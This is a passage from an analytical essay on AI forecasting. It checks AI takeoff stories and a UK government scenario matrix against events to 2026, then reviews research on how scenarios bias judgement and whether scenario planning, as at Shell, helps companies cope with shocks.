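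An earlier review, for which an AI did most of the analysis, called revenue the essay's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so the forecast's accuracy depends on whether Aschenbrenner meant one company or several.

Kokotajlo's 2021 post, *What 2026 looks like*, covers a period that is now almost over. He was roughly right that chatbots would be entertaining but shallow in 2022, and that AI assistants would become useful by 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that by February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. He expected AI to play the game Diplomacy at an expert level only in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league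 in 2022.

### Testing a matrix against events

The Government Office for Science assigned no probabilities to the five scenarios in its 2023 matrix, so we can't measure their calibration. We can instead check whether events have stayed within the scenarios' range, which scenario has come closest, and whether all five left out anything important.

The table compares its five uncertainties with events up to late 2026. The scores are rough judgements on the Office's scale from 1 to 5. The scenarios run until 2030.

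| Uncertainty | Events by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI completes software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and has solved a famous open problem in mathematics | 4 |
| Access | A few companies have the best systems, but freely downloadable models are months behind | 2 |
| Safety | No catastrophe, but some models substantially raise the risk of severe misuse | 3 |
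| Use | ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, with little effect on total employment | 4 |
| Cooperation | The United States and China compete, and American policy has moved from safety towards growth | 2 |

The task length comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most of the other evidence comes from the Government Office for Science's own 2026 revision.

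If we add up the differences between these scores and each scenario's, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" comes closest, with a total of 4, followed by "AI Disrupts the Workforce" (5), "AI 'Wild West'" (6), "AI Disappoints" (8) and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" (9). But lowering the score for use or cooperation by even one point would put "AI Disrupts the Workforce" first.

The scenario descriptions are a better reason to choose Knife's Edge. In that scenario, highly general systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may be too capable for anyone to test in all its uses. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The workforce scenario depends on narrow systems, whereas today's leading models are general. "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slower than many expected, already looks wrong for the years up to 2026.

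None of the five summaries describes a world where the best AI systems are closed and strong open models are close behind. The access scale made this hard to show, because one number had to cover both. The summaries also don't mention AI speeding up AI research, which could matter most for takeoff. The Office added this in its Take-Off scenario in June 2026, less than five months before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

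A match with Knife's Edge would therefore only partly reassure a department using the 2023 set. Its officials could have prepared for powerful systems controlled by a few companies and still have had no warning that those systems might soon improve much faster.

### How did other forecasters do?

Surveys let us compare the scenario writers' accuracy with that of people who simply answered questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers to analyse 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected AI to progress quickly.

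The forecasters' median predictions were very accurate on some tests. They expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7 percent. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 percent when the result was 81 percent, and the story's forecast for that test was also too high. They were too cautious about cybersecurity problems, predicting 62 percent when the result was 82 percent.

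Their forecasts were less accurate for effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. The story's revenue forecast for 2025 was much closer, although the story was published several months after the survey began, when newer figures were available.

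Todd's comparison covers 18 months and more kinds of forecasters. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but it reached 94 percent in September.

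The forecasts were least accurate in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but he notes that it showed the path its authors thought most likely, while most of the other forecasts were medians. Such a story can be expected to run somewhat ahead of events. Actual progress at 70 to 90 percent of its pace is therefore consistent with fairly good forecasting by its authors, even though the story was too fast on most measures.

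### Why this doesn't show which format predicts better

The record includes only a few stories, and Kokotajlo was the author or lead author of two of them. Their success may show that he is a good forecaster, whatever format he uses. He also had inside knowledge of OpenAI when he wrote the second.

The predictions within a story tend to succeed or fail together because many of them depend on how fast AI improves. A writer who assumed rapid progress will tend to be right about benchmarks, revenue and government interest if AI improves faster than most people expect, and wrong about all three if progress stalls. A dozen correct predictions from one story are therefore closer to one successful guess about speed than to a dozen separate successes.

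People also remember the stories that came true. Suppose 20 people each write a story with a 10 percent chance of looking roughly right by luck. The chance that at least one story looks right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Readers who see only the successful story will overrate both its author and its method.

Differences in detail make it even harder to compare a single storyline with a scenario matrix. As Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, vague statements are more likely to be true. A simple count of correct statements would favor the British officials because they were cautious and didn't commit to a single future.

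Even good forecasts for the next year may reveal little about takeoff. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's AI test results about as accurately as people who expected such machines later.

A fair comparison would randomly assign many forecasters to write one story, build a matrix or do neither, then ask them all for probabilities on the same dated questions. A common way to score each answer is to square the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.2² = 0.04 and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. With enough people and questions, each group's average score would show whether writing a story or building a matrix made forecasts more accurate.

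## What do one or several scenarios do to people's judgement?

Reading a scenario can give people good reason to change their minds if it describes a possibility they had missed. But experiments show that the number of scenarios and their level of detail also affect judgement in ways that have little to do with evidence.

### Why detail persuades

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension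 together.

The longer version cannot be more likely, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

The invasion makes the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of a suspension if there were an invasion, which is fairly high, and don't reduce it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is. The effect was smaller for a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption. Forecasters gave the drop a 0.22 percent chance on its own and a 0.36 percent chance together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The effect was probably smaller because most people think of high prices anyway. A scenario may therefore be most persuasive when it supplies a plausible cause that readers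 hadn't thought of.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so the second group may simply have learned of a route to a suspension that the first group had overlooked. But people make the same mistake when they see both versions. In another experiment, students read about a man chosen at random from a health survey and were asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second answer. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, only 29 percent made the mistake, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused much of it.

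A takeoff story might give readers good reason to raise their estimate of its likelihood if they had dismissed takeoff because they couldn't see how it would happen. The story could also lead them to think that its detailed version of events is more likely than takeoff in general. That would be a mistake, because takeoff in general includes that story and every other route.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them to estimate probabilities. They point out that people overestimate the probability of outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with equally likely outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A single storyline is usually a chain of likely steps.

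### Testing experts with one scenario, then several

Phadnis and colleagues studied transport experts at day-long workshops at three American agencies. The four scenarios came from a scenario matrix, and each workshop used three or four of them. The researchers grouped the experts by type of employer, then randomly assigned 10 to 15 of them to each scenario.

In the first two workshops, the experts gave their views three times:

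1. A few days beforehand, they said whether the agency should make each investment, such as a new rail line, and how sure they were.
2. They read one scenario, discussed it with the others assigned to it, and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future. They also vetoed between one and three investments as wasteful. Then they answered the original questions again.
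3. The groups presented their scenarios to each other and looked for robust choices among the investments. Then everyone answered a third time.

The first workshop, at a state transport department, produced 343 pairs of judgements, with one judgement in each pair made before the expert saw any scenarios and the other after the expert had seen them all. In 55 percent of the pairs, the expert changed the recommendation, the stated confidence, or both. The second workshop, at a seaport, produced 285 pairs, and experts changed their judgements in 69.5 percent of them. Average confidence at the port stayed almost the same, moving from 81.1 to 81.4 percent, because increases and decreases cancelled out. Confidence at the first workshop also showed no clear overall change, although judgements in favour of an investment fell from 274 to 249.

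The effect of a single scenario was more predictable. At the port, 288 of 404 judgements changed after the experts had worked with only one scenario:

| How the investment did in the expert's scenario | Changed judgements | Became more favourable | Became less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Wasteful | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |

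Each expert read about a randomly assigned future, so the experts had no reason to think their own scenario likelier than the others. Their recommendations for the real world still shifted towards investments that suited it. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 percent of their judgements, compared with 71 percent for the whole group. Part of that gap may exist because someone who is already certain cannot become more certain.

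The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether seeing several scenarios made people prefer more flexible strategies. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside without choosing projects. After the experts had seen all the scenarios, the share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65 to 50 percent. The share rose from 12 to 23 percent for the second most flexible strategy and from 7 to 11 percent for the most flexible one. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that support for specific projects may have stayed this high because the experts thought American roads and ports needed work immediately, whatever the future held.

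Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the 55 or 69.5 percent came from the scenarios. People sometimes answer the same question differently a few days later, and a day of discussion with other experts could change their minds even without scenarios.

The finding about single scenarios is stronger because the researchers could compare people given different scenarios. But the experts had voted on which investments were useful, so one persuasive colleague could have influenced both the vote and the later judgements. The evidence for the shift towards flexibility is 351 pairs of answers from only 27 people, which is weaker than 351 separate opinions would be.

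### Why experiments on confidence disagree

Earlier experiments with students had produced opposite results on confidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges around their forecasts of figures such as a company's profit margin or market share. Phadnis and colleagues report that the students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 students no scenario, one scenario or two, then asked them for forecasts covering the next 50 years on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

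The two experiments partly measured different things. Suppose a student expects a company's market share to be between 18 and 22 percent, then widens the range to between 10 and 30 percent after reading about a price war and the collapse of a rival. She now sees more possible outcomes, but she may also feel surer of her forecast because she has thought about it more. Schoemaker would count her wider range as a fall in confidence, while Kuhn and Sniezek would count her own higher rating as a rise. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence from uncertainty for this reason, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty.

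The designs differed in other ways. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges because they were considering the question again. His students chose business issues they knew something about, whereas the psychology students were asked about subjects on which few would have firm views, such as Chicago's murder rate in 50 years. A scenario may make people feel informed about an unfamiliar subject and remind them of complications in a familiar one.

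Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced a different error, framing bias, in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. People with this bias choose differently depending on how the options are worded. For instance, they might support a plan that saves 90 of 100 jobs but oppose one that loses 10. The students also rated their decisions as better with scenario planning than with traditional planning tools, but people may rate a decision more highly because they spent longer on it, even if it is no better.

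This result is consistent with the other two, since a person can be less easily swayed by wording and still be too confident. The safest conclusion is that scenarios can make people consider a wider range of outcomes but do not reliably make them doubt their own forecasts.

### When the branches add up to more than 100 percent

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to think through different ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

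The experts had also raised their estimates for events that never happened. This made their forecasts less accurate, although LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. The effect was stronger for scenarios about change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and question their own views. Foxes usually make better forecasts, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors because they took each possibility seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed most of the scenarios that didn't fit their theories.

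In an invented example, an official at the ministry gives takeoff a 20 percent chance and no takeoff 80 percent. She then imagines four versions of takeoff: the leading company informs the government, it hides its system, a foreign company gets there first, or criminals steal the system. Each seems to her about 15 percent likely, so takeoff now totals 60 percent. If she leaves "no takeoff" at 80 percent, her probabilities add up to 140 percent.

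She could divide everything by 1.4 to bring the total back to 100 percent. But takeoff would then have a 43 percent chance (60 ÷ 140), more than double her original estimate, even though she has learned only that it could happen in several ways. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock pointed out the problem to his experts, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise.

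The official would do better to estimate the overall chance of takeoff first, at 20 percent, and then divide that 20 percent among the four versions. Adding a fifth version would then lower her estimates for the other four without raising her estimate for takeoff. If one version showed her a route to takeoff that she had overlooked, she could raise the 20 percent, but she would have to do so openly and say why.

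This is another argument for writing probabilities on a branching scenario. Leaving them out avoids visible arithmetic mistakes, but readers may still form their own impressions of how likely each future is, and nobody can check whether those impressions add up to 100%.

### Can training prevent the problem?

Tetlock later helped test a version of scenario thinking that included such a check. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition in which people predicted world events, such as whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned participants to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

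The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar things had happened and to average several estimates. People who took the scenario course made more accurate forecasts than people with no training, but less accurate ones than people who took the probability course.

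The gains from training were small. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and someone who always answered 50 percent to a yes-or-no question would score 0.5. In the first week of a question, people working alone scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, they scored 0.40 with scenario training, the same as without training, and 0.36 with probability training. The researchers kept only the probability course for the second year.

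The experiment cannot show which part of the scenario course helped, so the benefit may have come from the warnings rather than from imagining futures. Its questions stayed open for about three months on average. People can often find a base rate for whether a prime minister will resign, but not for AI takeoff.

### Do opposite scenarios correct each other?

Planners often pair a hopeful scenario with a gloomy one so that neither dominates. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this with 68 business students who forecast sales of phones and tablets. All the students saw 20 weeks of past sales, and some also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong terms.

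The researchers had generated the sales figures, so they knew that the right forecast was always 125 units. Students without scenarios missed it by an average of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. Students were also overconfident with or without scenarios. Actual sales typically differed from the average by 12.5 or 25 units, depending on the product, but the students' answers implied a difference of only about 5 or 6 units in every group.

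The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. After high sales, the best case looked convincing, even though the rise was random. An official who reads one fast and one slow AI scenario could make the same mistake by believing the fast one after a surprising test result and the slow one after a disappointing new model.

This was a hard test for scenarios because sales varied randomly around a fixed average, so the scenarios contained no information that could improve the forecasts. A scenario that describes a real cause of change could improve a forecast. But the result shows that a balanced pair of scenarios doesn't guarantee balanced judgement. An earlier study by Schnaars and Topol, which Goodwin and colleagues review, added a middle scenario to the optimistic and pessimistic ones. People became more confident in their forecasts,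 but their forecasts didn't become more accurate.

Opposite scenarios can also make each other seem more extreme. In two experiments on product demand and a stock market index, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* compared people who saw only a best or worst case with people who also saw its opposite. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts for the same scenario and were more confident in them. Yet reading about a slump shouldn't change what someone expects during a boom. The corners of a scenario matrix are opposites by design, so officials may overestimate how much their needs would differ between them.

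The way a workshop begins can affect which scenarios people write. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Showing participants real but one-sided views of the business environment at the start could dramatically change how they saw the future and what scenarios they developed. People in an AI workshop that opened with METR's graph of task lengths might therefore choose different axes than if it had opened with a talk about failed predictions.

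### Letting go of an old strategy

Several scenarios can still help when people need to change course. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a business game in which the strategy that worked in the early rounds later stopped working. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy.

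This experiment is more relevant to a discontinuity than most of the others, because the players had to respond to a change instead of predicting a number. It also suggests that scenarios have the least effect on people with the most reason to trust the old approach. Similarly, the most certain experts in Phadnis and colleagues' study changed their minds least often. However, players had to switch strategies to succeed in the game, so it could not show whether scenarios also make people abandon strategies that still work.

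### Do the results carry over to AI?

None of these experiments asked about AI takeoff, but some of the effects could be stronger there, because people without a base rate have to rely more on what they can imagine. The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends questioning each detail in a story about the future. If a story includes an arms race with China, for example, a reader would ask how the writer knows it will be China.

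*AI 2027* supplies many vivid causes. These may make an early superintelligence feel plausible, as Alexander hoped, but readers can feel this without having judged the evidence well. The experiments also suggest that readers would start to prefer policies that suit the story. An official who has just read about Chinese spies stealing an AI model may want to spend more on security at AI companies, even if she thinks such a theft is unlikely.

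But a push towards expecting change can also improve judgement. Tetlock's experts already tended to predict too much change, so imagining more of it made their forecasts less accurate. Most of the groups that Todd compared had predicted too little change in AI. A dramatic scenario could have made their forecasts more accurate, though it would have made them less accurate if progress had stalled.

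Matrices and branching scenarios may make officials more willing to keep their options open, as several scenarios did for the transport experts. That is useful only if takeoff is gradual enough for officials to use those options, so those who come to prefer flexibility this way would still need to ask how quickly the ministry could act.

A sensible precaution is to write down probabilities before reading any scenarios, then explain every later change. Another is to use scenarios to decide which questions matter, but estimate the answers separately. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, combines scenario planning with forecasts from a large group of people. Its developers have applied it to how AI will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products. A vivid scenario could still sway forecasters who read it first, so the ministry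 could ask half of them for estimates before showing them any scenarios, then compare the two groups' estimates.

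## Do companies that use scenarios cope better with shocks?

The most famous evidence that scenarios help companies cope with shocks is Shell's experience in the 1973 oil crisis. Shell's planners had spent more than a year warning its managers about something similar when exporting countries cut production and the price of oil quadrupled. Wack (1985) gives the planners' account in *Scenarios*. Later historians are less sure that the scenarios made much difference, and studies of larger groups of companies haven't settled whether scenarios help.

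### What Shell's planners presented

Wack started with a scenario matrix. In 1970, his team at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured its national companies. The four scenarios pointed to simplistic, contradictory strategies, which didn't help managers choose. Soon afterwards, Shell's top managers had the same trouble with four worldwide scenarios.

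The planners then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning the consequences still to come from events that had already happened. Wack compares these consequences to the effects of heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges. Anyone who hears about the rain knows that it will affect the cities downstream within days, and in what order.

The planners studied each oil exporter's interests. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to keep increasing production. No exporter had both ample reserves and a good use for all the money, while the United States, Western Europe and Japan needed more imported oil every year. The planners concluded that a shortage was coming.

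In September 1972 they showed top managers six scenarios in two families. In the three A scenarios, oil supplies fell short around 1975, and either private companies solved the problem, governments stepped in, or an energy crisis followed. In the three B scenarios there was somehow enough oil, as most managers expected.

The B scenarios were meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One of them required "three miracles": large discoveries in every oil region, exporters willing to sell as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supplies. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of large enough discoveries. With three independent regions, the first miracle alone would have a probability of 0.3³, or about 3 percent.

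### How managers responded

Shell's top managers decided to use scenarios in head office and the larger national companies, and to warn governments. But over the next few months, at most a third of Shell's main decision centres actively prepared for the A scenarios. Wack later thought six scenarios had been far too many. In his second 1985 article, he recalls calling another futurist's set of six "impenetrable".

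In 1973 the planners dropped the B family and told managers that the disruption was certain. They said they didn't know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how countries would react. The new scenarios followed one path up to the disruption, then branched according to whether governments relied on markets or intervened. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the disruption by 5 and 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing early.

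The version of Shell's scenarios that Wack credits with changing managers' minds was closer to a single storyline with branches after the main event, although people usually cite Shell as a success for planning with several contrasting futures. A confident warning may have moved managers more than an even-handed set of possibilities. We can't be sure, because the signs of a shortage were also stronger by 1973, and Wack admits that the oil embargo that October convinced any managers who still had doubts.

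Wack's team gave managers specific warnings. It told those in exploration that they were about to lose most of their concessions, the rights to extract oil in other countries. It told those in refining and transport that demand for oil would no longer grow faster than the economy, so new refineries and tankers might stand idle. Shell also gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently. Wack believes this helped Shell adjust faster.

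### How much did the scenarios cause?

Shell's planners were much better at foreseeing the kind of shock than its size. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, notes that in January 1973 the highest oil price in any of their scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist a year later, had privately guessed $10 to $12, and says the actual rise was in line with this. The planners had also expected the disruption about two years later than it came.

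Other oil companies also expected supply problems. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), by the historian Jenny Andersson, mentions a 1967 BP study that predicted the exporters would restrict supply. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) reports that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. If Shell's rivals had similar warnings, foresight alone cannot explain why Shell did better. Shell's profits after the crisis also prove little, because the price rise brought spectacular profits to oil companies in general.

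The historian Bretton Fosbrook, who wrote *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's strategy. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook thinks they matter more in business teaching than in business history, and that Wack and his colleagues built up Wack's reputation afterwards. Turnbull accepts part of this criticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence Shell. Andersson argues that Shell also used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that the world still needed large oil companies. If so, Shell had a reason to claim that the scenarios had succeeded, whether or not they had.

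Shell's specific decisions are better evidence than its general success. According to the introduction to Wack's article, other companies stockpiled oil after war broke out between Iran and Iraq in 1980, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. Jefferson recalls using a scenario called "Hard Times", in which oil prices rose sharply and then fell, to talk Shell's refining managers out of expanding in 1981. In his experience, the scenario team helped mostly by discouraging overly optimistic investments.

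But scenarios also contributed to an expensive mistake. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power taking a much larger share of the energy market. In 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. It sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that it couldn't build the reactor profitably. A former head of Shell's planning group said the scenario work had "resulted directly" in the company's investments in coal and nuclear power.

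Accounts of the next oil shock conflict as well. The business magazine strategy+business lists the 1979 price rise among the events that scenarios warned Shell about. Jefferson says that he suspected from 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, but that only one other member of the scenario team agreed. The team's June 1978 report briefly mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Jefferson complains that Wack and the other senior planner, Ted Newland, ignored the growing danger. His account may be self-serving, since he is describing an argument he won, but it shows how easily a company can remember a passing mention as a clear warning.

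Scenarios can help a company respond even to events they missed. Vecchiato studied Shell's investments in Russia between 1994 and 2016 and found that its scenarios missed some major events there but correctly included the growing importance of gas and pipelines, and of government intervention. Vecchiato concludes that this helped managers notice changes and respond successfully. The study covers only one company, so it can't show how Shell would have responded without scenarios.

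### Two other decisions

The American delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of shops, in 2001. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* traces the purchase to "Brave New World", one of four scenarios that senior managers had considered. The scenario described a global market with far fewer regulations than UPS faced at the time, and it convinced managers to invest in shops. The purchase added more than 3,500 locations to a network built around large sorting centres.

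This is good evidence that a scenario influenced what a company did. It does not show that UPS earned more as a result, or rule out that it would have bought the shops anyway. UPS considered four futures, but one had most of the influence. The transport experts in the previous section also came to favour whatever suited the scenario they had worked on. A company in this position should check whether the investment would still make sense in its other scenarios.

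The same article describes a credit union, a bank owned by its customers, whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers considered scenarios in which they couldn't depend on Enron for growth, and began to rely on it less. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and the credit union survived. The managers didn't need to predict the fraud at Enron, because planning to do without the company would have been useful whatever the reason for losing it.

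This case comes closer to passing all four tests than the UPS case does, because the scenario led to an action that helped in a real shock. But writers choose such cases because they turned out well.

### Do companies that plan ahead earn more?

Researchers can avoid relying on selected stories by comparing many companies. The 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis from the first section did this in two British industries, water supply and IT consultancy. Its results may reflect reverse causation, meaning that success leads companies to use scenarios rather than the other way round.

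Suppose an industry has 40 strong companies and 60 weak ones. Strong companies can more easily afford planners, so 30 of them use scenarios, compared with 15 of the weak ones. When a shock hits, 80 percent of the strong companies and 40 percent of the weak ones survive, whether or not they use scenarios.

| | Strong companies | Weak companies | Total surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use scenarios | 24 of 30 survive | 6 of 15 survive | 30 of 45 (67%) |
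| Don't use scenarios | 8 of 10 survive | 18 of 45 survive | 26 of 55 (47%) |

Companies that used scenarios have a survival rate 20 percentage points higher than companies that didn't, although the scenarios had no effect. Comparing strong companies only with other strong companies would remove the error caused by differences in strength, but researchers rarely know everything that makes a company strong.

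Comparing companies could also understate how much scenarios help. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017), a review, cites several studies in which companies were more likely to adopt scenarios when their markets became unpredictable. Companies that use scenarios could therefore do worse than others because their markets are more dangerous, even if the scenarios help. Similarly, people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to those at risk.

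The most ambitious study, *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018), assessed large European companies' planning in 2008 and their results years later. It compared how much each company needed to look ahead, given its environment, with how well developed its methods were for doing so. It classed companies as "vigilant" if the two matched. The others were "vulnerable", "in danger" or, if they did more than they needed to, "neurotic".

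The researchers then looked at results from 2015, which Rohrbeck (2018) gives in a presentation:

| | All companies | Vigilant companies | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability | 12% | 16% | 9–10% |
| Growth in market value | 25% | 75% | −6% to 38% |

*Corporate foresight improves company performance* (Schrøder, 2018), an article from the researchers' university, reports these results as 33 percent higher profitability and 200 percent higher growth. Both figures are correct, but the 33 percent is a gap of only four percentage points. The "neurotic" companies were also less profitable than average, so doing more to look ahead was not always better.

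Measuring the companies in 2008 solves part of the problem, because profits in 2015 can't have paid for planners seven years earlier. But a company that was already well managed in 2008 was likely to have good planners then and good results later.

The sample was also small. Schrøder says the researchers followed 70 companies and that only about one company in five prepares strategically for changes in its market. One-fifth of 70 is 14, so two or three exceptional companies could noticeably change a group's average. The World Economic Forum (2023) puts the sample at close to 90. The difference may be due to companies that dropped out before 2015. If some of those went bankrupt or were taken over, the averages would leave out the companies that coped worst.

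The study's most important limitation for comparing formats is that it measured corporate foresight in general. This can include following trends and looking for new technologies as well as writing scenarios, so a company could have been vigilant without building a scenario matrix. The results support looking ahead in a way that suits the company's situation, but they don't show that scenarios are what helps.

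### Four organisations before and after

Another approach is to give scenarios to an organisation and measure what changes. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) did this with 42 people at four organisations to find out whether scenario planning made an organisation more agile, meaning better at noticing changes and responding quickly.

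The researchers interviewed about six people in each organisation, then held workshops in which participants chose the axes of a two-by-two matrix. The researchers wrote the scenarios and revised them after hearing from participants. In later workshops, participants rated the risks and benefits of their current strategies in each scenario. The process took about four months. Participants filled in a survey about their organisation's agility at the start of the first workshop and at the end of the last.

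The survey covered four abilities: setting strategy, noticing change, testing ideas and putting them into practice. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average scores changed by only 0.06 to 0.11 points, which could easily have happened by chance.

This is a disappointing result for a method that consultants often recommend for becoming more agile, but it is weak evidence that scenarios don't work. The researchers had calculated that they needed 45 people, and they had no comparison group. They also repeated the survey before anyone had time to act on the scenarios. The survey measured people's opinions of their organisation, which could get worse even as the organisation improved. A manager who discovers in a workshop that her company would take six months to replace a supplier may give it a lower score, then go back to work and fix the problem.

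Managers' beliefs may still affect whether a company survives. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* describes a study of two railroad companies that used 25 years of their letters to shareholders. The company that survived had developed a new strategy to fit its changing environment. This fits Wack's view that large, well-run companies often fail because their managers cannot see past old assumptions. But the study covers only two companies, and it doesn't show that a workshop could have saved the one that failed.

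### What reviews conclude

Balarezo and Nielsen started with 409 articles on scenario planning and kept 137 that offered theory, evidence or detailed cases. They concluded that there was too little evidence that scenario planning benefits people and organisations. Much of the evidence may also be unreliable, because it comes from practitioners describing their own projects. They found no theoretical or empirical reason to prefer one way of building scenarios over another.

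The number of articles on scenario planning has grown much faster than the evidence. Varum and Melo's earlier review, *Directions in Scenario Planning Literature*, examined 101 articles published up to 2006, about 70 percent of which had appeared since 2000. It repeats a concern that researchers had never properly tested most methods for building scenarios.

Learning from failures would help. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, by Gerard Hodgkinson and Mark Healey, argues that success stories are very weak evidence because they don't show when scenario planning stops working or why it works. The two researchers therefore start from an unsuccessful exercise. Shell's nuclear investment could be studied the same way. Some people at Shell knew in 1971 that nuclear plants took a long time to build. A planner could ask why that knowledge didn't stop the purchase, and whether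 the scenario made the investment look safer than it was.

No published study appears to have compared the later performance of companies that received a single storyline with that of companies that received a matrix. Rohrbeck and Kum did not separate the two formats, Chermack and colleagues used only matrices, and the Shell case mixes both. Any claim that one format helps companies cope better with shocks therefore relies on theory, individual cases or experiments on judgement.

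### What a fair test would look like

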